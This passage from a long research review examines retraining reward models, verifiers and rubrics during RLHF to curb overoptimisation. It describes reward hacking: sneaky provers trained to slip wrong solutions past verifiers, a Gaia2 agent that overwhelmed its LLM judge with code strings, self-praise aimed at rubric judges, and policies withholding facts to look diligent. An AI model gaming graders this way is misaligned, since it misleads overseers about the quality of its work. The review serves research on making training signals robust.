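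The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds with no stopping rule, so the only evidence of a plateau comes from the fourth round. Slow improvement over ten rounds would be hard to tell from a plateau in these data.

Every round restarts from the same policy and lasts for the same number of steps, so round 1 works as a frozen control for the later rounds, and the improvement must come from the reward model. The Llama 2 project lacked such a control.

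The improvement could still come from more data instead of fresher data, because the pool grew from about 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. The amount may matter a great deal at this scale. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, although their data and training settings were different. Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, and this too was much better than round 1, especially at high KL distances. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even without a larger pool, though this configuration had only four seeds, while the others had eight. They didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, which would have shown how much of the remaining improvement came from volume alone.

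### Old data and old policies

Pooling all past comparisons did better than using only the newest ones or drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The advantage was largest between 50 and 200 nats and was already present in round 2. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest data. Ensuring that the sample contained every instruction exactly once made little difference.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the larger dataset. Coverage may be another reason, because a policy that restarts has to pass again through the kinds of response it wrote in earlier rounds, and the newest comparisons may contain few of them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* makes the related point that labelling only the optimised model's outputs reveals a grader's error if the outputs are concentrated on it, but misses the error if training has driven the model away from it. If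 the grader underrates a good kind of response, that kind would become rare, and nobody would label enough examples to correct the score.

Keeping old reward models worked less well than keeping old data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds was no better than using the newest reward model alone, and averaging the models' weights helped only at moderate KL distances. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the data by round 4. Early reward models were not trained on later policies' responses, so their scores for those responses may be of little use unless the models are large enough to generalise.

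Restarting the policy was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, using sampled data, it overoptimised again in round 2, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Policies that restarted with the same kind of data improved every time. They attribute this to the loss of variety after prolonged training, which can stop a policy from improving even when the new reward model correctly gives its usual answer a low score.

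They also tried starting each round with weights between those from the start and end of the previous round. Results improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

These failures matter for the k-round formula because it describes a policy that continues from one round to the next. The formula predicts a large gain if each round ends before quality has fallen far. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps whether or not quality had fallen, and the damage from one round carried over into the next. They recommend paying attention to early stopping if the policy doesn't restart, but a developer without a gold reward model may not know when to stop.

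Restarting has drawbacks too. It discards earlier gains and doesn't prevent every kind of regression. Llama 2's training also restarted between versions, but V3 still became worse at rhyming.

### When the averages agree

Wolf and colleagues wanted a measure that would notice disagreement about the best-scoring responses even if the average scores matched. They first rescaled the scores from both reward models to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This doesn't change how either model ranks the responses. They then compared the two distributions of scores using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

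$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(p,p')}+\overline{k(g,g')}-2\,\overline{k(p,g)}$$

Here p and p′ are two scores from the reward model under test, g and g′ are two gold scores, and the bars indicate averages over many pairs. The function k measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, scores are on average as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own, so the MMD is zero. The MMD increases as the distributions separate.

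Suppose four responses have gold scores of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the reward model scores them at −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Both sets have a mean of zero and a variance of one. But the reward model rates the fourth response far above the other three, although its gold score is the same as the third's. Training would push the policy strongly towards the fourth response and similar ones.

In the experiment, the MMD fell while the policy's responses were becoming more like those in each round's training data. It rose again at high KL distances in all four rounds, fastest in round 1. By the later rounds the average scores were much closer, so a developer who looked only at averages could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Because errors among the highest-scoring responses influence the policy most, a rising MMD is an early sign that further training may widen the gap between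 the averages again.

A low MMD is less informative because the MMD ignores which response received which score. A reward model that assigned exactly the right set of scores to the wrong responses would have an MMD of zero. In the final round, training on only the newest comparisons kept the MMD consistently low, yet pooling produced better policies.

A policy can also learn a specific exploit while its average score rises. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters without updating the reward models. Policies trained against a reward model built on Llama ended with a higher average gold score than they started with. But in a separate test of 300 simple factual questions, the two kinds of policy left 67% and 98% unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training. They typically explained how to look up the answer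 instead. The reward model gave high scores to responses that looked diligent, whether or not they contained the fact.

### What a stable reward model would be

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider whether repeated retraining should converge at all. They draw on performative prediction, a theory of predictive models whose use changes what they predict. For example, a bank's credit model may lead applicants to change how they manage their accounts, which makes the model less accurate. A reward model has a similar effect because it shapes the policy that writes the next responses it scores.

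A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's responses, gives the same reward model back. If φ stands for the reward model's parameters and D(φ) for the prompts and responses that result from training a policy against it, the condition is

$$\phi_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\big[\text{loss}(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

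Wolf and colleagues reason that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised, since it would still be as accurate as possible on its own policy's responses. A performatively optimal reward model meets a stricter condition, which is that no other reward model has a lower loss on the responses of the policy trained against it. A stable reward model needn't be optimal, and "as accurate as possible" may still be inaccurate if the network is too small.

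According to a theorem from 2020, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, with the remaining distance shrinking by a constant factor each round, under three conditions:

- The loss changes smoothly with the parameters and the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.
- A small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses by only a proportionately small amount.

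Wolf and colleagues point out that the third condition generally fails, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy. According to the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, raising one response's score by 0.001 makes it about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others with their penalty of 0.0001. With a penalty of 0.04, the same change makes it 2.5% more likely. A training run of 6,000 steps stops well short of this optimum, but the comparison suggests that a stronger penalty would make retraining more likely to settle.

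The second condition fails too, because large neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge here, though it still could, since the conditions aren't necessary for convergence. The theorem also covers retraining on only the newest data, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling data. They didn't test whether the reward models from successive rounds became more alike.

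### How retraining could reinforce an error

Even if retraining settles, it may settle in a bad place. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start from the fact that whatever the policy writes today becomes training data for the next reward model. Ordinary policy training ignores this effect. They derive the correction that a policy would add to its reward if training took the effect into account. In a simplified form, for a reward model that learns from true quality scores u, the correction is

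$$-\big(r(x,y)-u(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The last factor measures how strongly training on the response would change its own score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated responses, especially those the next update would correct most, and raises it for underrated ones. Gauthier and colleagues argue that without this correction, a policy can exploit the reward model's errors and produce data that reinforces them, which they call alignment collapse.

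The first experiment used no language model. The policy was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality was a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network trained on a continually refreshed buffer of 50 samples. Under ordinary retraining, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, it reached the peak and stayed. This drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, presumably because fitting the newest samples then worsened its fit elsewhere. A larger reward model helped ordinary retraining considerably.

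The second experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and 500 iterations of choosing the best of eight responses. On 817 questions, the corrected policy beat the ordinarily retrained policy in 63.2% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. However, this version consulted the labelling model whenever it chose a response, which gave it an advantage over ordinary retraining. A version that instead estimated the correction from recent changes in the reward model's scores won 54.6%. Only the final layer of the reward model was trainable, which limited its capacity and may have made collapse more likely. The win rates compare finished policies, so they don't show that ordinary retraining made the policy worse over time.

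The theory is more pessimistic than the results of Wolf and colleagues, but the experiments are compatible with those results. In both sets of experiments, problems arose when the policy continued from one update to the next, and larger reward models made the process more reliable. Restarting the policy and pooling all data avoided the worst problems.

### Newer models and other judges

Wolf and colleagues used models far smaller than those that companies deploy. They justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that a policy's size doesn't affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and they list this finding among the results that need more study.

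They also used only PPO, with one very weak KL penalty, which may have made round 1 look worse than it would in practice. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, which used a different algorithm and a stronger penalty, the gold score levelled off without collapsing, and it fell noticeably only in an exploratory run with a looser penalty. If a single round doesn't end in collapse, retraining has less damage to prevent. It would still have plenty to correct, since between 41% and 66% of the increase in the reward model's score was not matched by an increase in the gold score.

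A small experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes close to a frozen control with a larger policy. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The policy's win rate was 21.0% with a fixed reward model and 57.6% when they retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples. This is a large effect, though the second figure comes from a single seed. Keeping the reward model fixed but changing the policy's training algorithm gave 60.0%, and combining that change with retraining gave 62.3%. Developers who combine retraining with other precautions may therefore see a much smaller benefit from retraining.

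The gold reward model is a more basic limitation, because in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues it both labels the data and scores the result. Its labels are perfectly consistent, whereas InstructGPT's annotators disagreed more than a quarter of the time. A reward model would therefore probably learn less from a thousand human comparisons than from a thousand gold-labeled ones. And if the policy learns to produce a kind of response that the gold reward model overrates, the simulation records this as an improvement.

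Later studies partly address this by using additional judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rescored its summarisation policies with a second gold reward model and an unrelated language model. This changed the win rates but not the ranking of the methods. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold reward models and checked them against judges from another family of models, which agreed with the gold scores on about 86% of pairs. However, all the judges are learned models and could share a fault.

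Gao and colleagues think the main limitation of their simulation is that it can't represent a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If retraining brings a reward model closer to a labeller's mistakes, such as the preference of Anthropic's crowdworkers for invented web addresses, a simulation would record this as a smaller gap.

*Alignment Tampering* comes closest to repeating the most robust configuration with a different labeller. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and the researchers restarted the policy. Even so, retraining largely suppressed the unwanted bias only in round 5. An experiment that ended after four rounds and measured only average quality could have missed both the bias and its later decline.

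None of these simulations involves a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do so, and warned that their formula might break down for models that are. A policy with 410 million parameters is too small to test whether it does.

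## Updating the grader during training on reasoning and rubric tasks

The simulations by Wolf and colleagues used a learned gold reward model to judge quality. Many mathematics problems have a known answer, and a short program can check whether a solution reaches it. Researchers can then count a grader's mistakes on the policy's newest outputs without paying annotators or relying on another learned model. However, the program checks only the final answer, and faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number.

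### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI trained a language model, the prover, to solve grade-school word problems in two roles. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The prover earned reward for high-scoring solutions that were correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

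In each round, the researchers trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a prover against that verifier with PPO. Both models started from the same checkpoints every round, and new solutions replaced some of the old ones in the mixture, so later verifiers trained on different solutions from the round 0 verifier but the same number of them. The round 0 verifier is therefore a cleaner frozen control than the one in the pooled runs of Wolf and colleagues, whose later reward models also had more data.

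The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for other solutions to the same problem. In the sneaky role, a solution that scores 1.2 points above average earns 1.2 if its answer is wrong and −1.2 if it is right. Any solution below the average gets −1, right or wrong. In the helpful role, the rewards of 1.2 and −1.2 are swapped, so the right answer earns 1.2.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers and recorded how many steps of reinforcement learning each one needed to succeed, rather than reporting how often each verifier caught deceptive solutions. Two of the attackers played only the sneaky role, with different reward formulas, and succeeded once 95% of their answers were wrong and their wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third attacker simply maximised the verifier's score, as an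 ordinary policy would, and succeeded if its accuracy fell below 20%.

Over five rounds, attackers generally needed increasingly many steps to find exploits. Against a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of them succeeded after round 0 within the limit of 8,000 steps. A verifier built with a thousandth remained exploitable by two of the three attackers until round 4. This is good evidence that exploits became harder to find, because the attackers started a new search each round and a program, not a learned judge, decided which answers were wrong. However, the researchers tuned the smaller verifier's mixture of old and new solutions based on whether robustness rose over the rounds, so its results may somewhat overstate the improvement. They also acknowledge that three attacks are far from a complete test.

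They also gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover of the same round, and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. Later verifiers did better, even when choosing from many solutions. Because the prover changed along with the verifier, some of this improvement may have come from clearer solutions.

### When the game failed to make the verifier more robust

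Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier with as much compute as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, a developer who builds the grader and the policy from the same model may gain less from retraining the grader.

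The reward formula also affected the results. In one variant, a solution whose correctness did not fit the role got a fixed penalty regardless of its score. The number of steps until the sneaky prover succeeded then fell from round 1 to round 3 and started to rise again only in round 5. The two roles also quickly developed different styles in this variant. A very small classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training, but with the main formula it did little better than chance by the last round.

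The results were probably poor because a verifier can learn to tell the helpful style from the sneaky one without checking any mathematics. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect, so this reduces its loss. Retraining on GPT-4's answers in adversarial preference optimization carries the same risk.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, which is closer to ordinary retraining. The prover trained on the verifier's score alone until its accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then added its correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. Overoptimisation generally began later in each successive round, although one verifier got somewhat worse along the way. Medium-sized verifiers benefited most. When the researchers attacked these verifiers with sneaky provers, robustness increased over the rounds in some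 cases but not others. Training against a policy that drifts into exploits therefore protected less reliably against a deliberate search for them.

The paper also proves that if the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond optimally, the game has an equilibrium exactly when some verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover could write. This property is stronger than the equilibrium in Juneja and colleagues' game, where the grader could still make errors. But the proof allows provers to be any function from problems to solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues say they have no guarantee that training neural networks would find the equilibrium efficiently.

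### What human checkers could detect

The project aimed to make solutions easier for people to check. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as the initial prover's, although the helpful prover had become substantially more accurate at solving problems. It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness.

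For the sneaky prover, by contrast, contractors' accuracy fell over the rounds, though they could still identify most of its wrong solutions. In GPT-4's ratings of short portions of these solutions, most portions became sounder while at least one remained clearly flawed. One solution from a late round was sound except that it translated a single sentence into the wrong equation.

The human result for sneaky solutions is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. If the decline is real, retraining made the remaining exploits harder for people to spot as well as harder for an attacker to find. A developer who relies on people to inspect samples, as Meta did when it noticed Llama 2's bad rhymes, might then miss more exploits in later rounds.

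### Replaying a little old data

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler alternative to PPO that the later projects in this section use. The policy writes a group of responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses that scored above average more likely.

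The paper also describes a version in which the researchers retrained the reward model after each round. They built new training data from the policy's latest responses and labelled it by whether the answers were right. They then continued training the old reward model on this data, with 10% of historical data mixed in. They also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy.

*DeepSeekMath* reports two rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on two standard sets of mathematics problems improved considerably, mostly in the first round. Accuracy was measured against known answers, so it didn't depend on the reward model. But there was no matched run with a frozen reward model, and longer training alone might also have improved accuracy. The paper doesn't count exploits or compare its 10% share of old data with other shares. The results therefore add little to the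 finding of Wolf and colleagues that keeping all past comparisons works best.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, with fixed rules that checked accuracy and format. It used rules because its researchers had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also gave up on process reward models, partly because these would have needed a retraining pipeline.

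### Updating the reward model at every step

Rules also make mistakes, rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based checker called Math-Verify. They found that 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. They therefore used the checker to keep a more flexible reward model up to date.

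Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the known answer and the policy's response. In every training step, the policy first trains with GRPO on the reward model's scores, and then the reward model trains on pairs of solutions. The preferred solution in each pair is a policy response that Math-Verify accepts. A language model produces the rejected solution by rewriting that response to end in a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify still accepts it.

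They compared this method with a frozen reward model and with Math-Verify alone as the reward. All runs made ten passes through 10,000 problems. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
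| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For Qwen, the paper prints averages of 54.9% for the starting model and 38.9% for the frozen reward model, which don't match its scores on the individual benchmarks. The table uses the averages of those scores.)

With the reward model frozen, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum while accuracy collapsed from around step 120. This happened with both policies. When the reward model was updated, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. This is one of the clearest comparisons with a frozen reward model. Known answers again provided a measure of quality independent of the reward model. Hong and colleagues infer the exploits from the gap between reward and accuracy, and do not count individual cases.

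Hong and colleagues conclude that updating a reward model can prevent reward hacking, but the Math-Verify rule alone also prevented the collapse and came within about half a point of the full method on both models. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a reliable source of correct answers, and the updated reward model added only a little. The method can't update the reward model at all on tasks without such a rule, which they list as a limitation.

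It is also unclear how the updates stopped the exploits. The policy's high-scoring wrong solutions never enter the reward model's training data, because the rejected examples are rewritten versions of correct solutions. The updates may have taught the reward model to give more weight to the final answer. Or they may have changed its scores often enough that no exploit kept scoring high for long. In that case, a policy trained against the final, frozen version could collapse again, but nobody has reported that test for this reward model.

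The frozen reward model scored 89.4% on a standard benchmark for verifiers, and the updated one stayed at around 89.7% throughout training. These scores would not have revealed that the policy would collapse with the frozen model but not with the updated one. Adv-RM and MetaRM showed a similar mismatch between benchmark accuracy and training outcome.

### Training the verifier by reinforcement learning

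*RL Tango* (2025) pairs two 7-billion-parameter models. The generator writes solutions in steps, and the verifier writes a judgment of each step and then an overall verdict. The verifier earns reward when this verdict matches whether the final answer is right, plus a smaller reward for using the correct format. The generator earns reward for the right answer and for every step the verifier approves.

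The researchers, from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trained the verifier alone for 40 steps, then updated it once for every three generator updates. The generator trained for 200 steps in all. Early on, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer. Any method that retrains a grader on the policy's own outputs could have a similar problem if the policy is very weak or very strong.

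Generators trained with the verifier averaged 46.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer. They reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 60 training steps instead of 200, although this doesn't count the compute used to train and run the verifier. The verifier also did well on an independent test of finding errors in individual reasoning steps, even though it had never trained on step labels.

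These results show that feedback on individual steps can help, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of updating the verifier, because ordinary GRPO has no learned verifier to freeze. The researchers tested a frozen verifier only on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. With this verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than with ordinary GRPO. *RL Tango* attributes this to inaccurate feedback from the untrained verifier. The test is therefore evidence that a bad verifier slows learning, not that a policy had learned to exploit a verifier that was once good.

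The main runs also offered little opportunity for exploits. Under GRPO, the researchers reduced the weight of the verifier's feedback from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, partly to limit reward hacking. By the end, the known answers determined almost the entire reward. The researchers did not count exploits. A verifier trained only on final answers is not directly rewarded for catching a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly.

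### Hard proofs as training data for the verifier

A mathematical proof has no final answer to check, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with human judgments. Mathematical experts gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems it found in a proof and give a score close to the experts'.

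This reward was exploitable too, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. After they added its verdict to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier both contributed to the reward and rated the analyses, the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

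A proof generator then trained on the verifier's scores. As it improved, it wrote proofs whose errors the verifier often missed in a single attempt, and these became training data for the next verifier. Experts first labelled them with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. Later, an automated process took over:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the problem is real.
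3. If enough valid analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis finds a real problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Repeated attempts help with errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If it detects a flaw in one attempt out of ten, thirty independent attempts have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the verifier never detects the flaw, all thirty attempts pass, the process labels the proof correct, and the next verifier trains on that mistake. Self-rewarding models carry a similar risk, although the experts' earlier labels give this verifier some protection.

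In the last two iterations, this process replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but don't give the rate. The rate for proofs that the process labelled 1 would be especially useful, because a shared blind spot would appear there.

Experts independent of the verifier marked the final model's best proofs for recent competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and on the others the generator usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. These results are strong evidence that the verifier remained useful for selecting proofs. The final verifier also scored a comparison with other companies' models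 on 91 easier problems, so that comparison was not independent.

The contribution of the updates is harder to judge because Shao and colleagues don't compare the result with a run in which the verifier stayed fixed after the first iteration, or report how often successive generators fooled successive verifiers. In each iteration, the generator also started from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify proofs. This might be a disadvantage, since a verifier as large as its prover did not become more robust in the prover-verifier experiments. However, unlike the sneaky prover in those experiments, DeepSeek's generator was not rewarded specifically for wrong proofs, although a flawed proof that fooled the verifier still earned a high score. DeepSeek's verifier could also use far more computation per proof.

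### Repairing a verifier after an exploit

Sometimes developers discover an exploit during training and change the grader by hand. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents that use software tools, describes one case. Its verifier relies partly on a language model to judge whether an agent's actions meet the task's requirements. When the researchers used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted failed attempts. The researchers added a general check on the style of the output and report that this prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

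This is a direct before-and-after comparison, and training a policy again is a better test than replaying the old exploit. But the description includes no rates, and an exploit that raised the reward less visibly might have gone unnoticed both times.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows how to measure such rates. The researchers wrote a set of rules as executable code, so that an exact verifier could judge both the outcome and the process behind every response. They then made seven verifiers, each with a fault in one stage of the pipeline, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each. The exact verifier also scored every response, which showed how far the training reward had diverged from the exact score at each step. None of the faulty verifiers changed during training. If someone repaired one partway through, the same set-up could show how many exploits disappeared and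 whether new ones replaced them.

### Rubrics that change during training

Developers increasingly grade essays, medical advice and research reports against a rubric instead of a known answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a language model judge checks the response against them one by one. A policy may satisfy every criterion with a poor response, or the judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models added lengthy praise of their own answers to fool the judge.

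Policies can exploit fixed rubrics much as they exploit fixed reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a policy's quality with a signal independent of the training judge and the rubrics, and found that this signal diverged from the reward late in training. To address this, the paper randomly dropped some criteria at each training step so that the policy could not rely on any particular one. This constantly changes the reward but adds no new information about what the policy has learned to exploit.

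Other methods write new criteria in response to the policy's outputs:

- DR Tulu's developers kept adding negative criteria for reward hacking that they detected during training, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). (DR Tulu is a model for writing research reports.)
- Some researchers derive criteria by comparing the policy's responses with reference answers, while others train a model that writes rubrics alongside the policy. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes both approaches.
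- *RuACT* (2026) splits a criterion into finer ones once every response to a prompt passes it.

The last method accepts a new criterion only if some responses pass it and others fail. Suppose all 16 responses to a medical question pass the criterion "explains the risks". GRPO compares responses within the group, so this criterion no longer affects training. A language model then proposes more specific criteria without seeing the responses. If five of the 16 responses pass "names a specific risk", that criterion is eligible. The method keeps up to three eligible criteria. The original criterion and its replacements share the same total weight.

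This makes the rewards differ again, but the differences may not reflect quality. A criterion that favoured long answers would also give the responses different rewards and could pass the test. MetaRM's method of spreading out scores has the same limitation. Because the proposing model isn't given the responses, it can't write a new criterion to target an exploit the policy has just learned.

DR Tulu's negative criteria target exploits only after they have been detected. *RubricArmor* objects more broadly that changing rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. Attackers like Adv-RM's are a response to the same problem. In a survey of graders for robots, *No Free Checker* (2026) argues that a single correction stops working after the next round of training, because the policy moves towards whatever the grader still gets wrong. If so, developers would have to keep revising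 a rubric for as long as they train on it.

Evaluation is also harder without known answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts its rubrics to the policy's responses and uses three stronger language models to evaluate the results on separate prompts. This evaluation can reveal mistakes specific to the weaker training judge, but not a preference that all the judges share or a quality that none of the criteria mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to counting exploits by having an independent panel of judges check which criteria the training judge wrongly credited. But it compares fixed judges of different strengths, so developers can't use its error rates to determine how much an updated rubric or judge would have helped.

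## What the measures of convergence show and what they leave unchecked

Developers who retrain a reward model usually judge progress by whether a metric levels off or stops getting worse. The metric may be accuracy on human comparisons, agreement with another reward model, an attacker's success rate, or the gap between reward and true quality. Any of these can level off while exploits remain. Several groups have measured how well accuracy on human comparisons predicts what happens when a policy trains against the reward model.

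### Preference accuracy

Preference accuracy drops when a reward model ranks many ordinary pairs wrongly, so it can show that a reward model is poor overall or that retraining has damaged it. Rare errors barely affect accuracy. If an exploit occurs in one response out of 10,000, a test set of 1,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of containing an example, and ranking that pair wrongly would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

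Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each served as the gold reward model for the other nine, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers trained one policy on the gold reward model and one on the other reward model, then divided the second policy's gain in gold score by the first's. If the second policy gains 1.5 points and the first gains 2, the ratio is 0.75, and a quarter of the possible improvement is lost.

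The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy is therefore informative, but less so for PPO, which optimises harder. Reward models with similar accuracy also led to policies of quite different quality.

One reason is that accuracy counts errors without showing what kind they are. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. The relation that Wen and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

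$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

where s is the share of any increase in the score that is real. At 75% accuracy, half of the increase is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths is. Quality never falls under this assumption, however hard the policy optimises. In the experiments with best-of-n sampling, some pairings behaved roughly this way, while in others with similar accuracy the gold score clearly declined. The declines must come from systematic errors, which are the ones that matter for exploits.

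Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested a larger range of reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. The researchers then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks:

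| Reward models used in PPO | Benchmark score | Policy's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model line, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three made deliberately poor | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different chat model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but among the decent ones a difference of almost 19 points had no visible effect on the policy. The three highest-scoring reward models hardly improved it at all. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy. (The prover-verifier experiments point the other way, since a verifier as large as its prover did not become more robust. Both findings can hold, because a closely matched grader may be more useful for ordinary training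 and also easier to deceive.)

These PPO results are little help in detecting exploits, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. Two reward models can produce the same peak quality even if quality collapses soon afterwards with one and stays level with the other. The results do show that small gains in accuracy are weak evidence of anything. In adversarial preference optimization, for example, accuracy rose by less than a point after the first round.

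Older benchmarks seem less reliable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of policies trained on those models. RewardBench scores also barely reflected the benefits of Adv-RM.

Accuracy is more useful when developers use the reward model only to select among responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, but not necessarily for reinforcement learning when training time is limited. Meta's accuracy figures for Llama 2 may therefore be more informative about the versions that used only rejection sampling than about the last one, which also used PPO.

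### Which pairs the test contains

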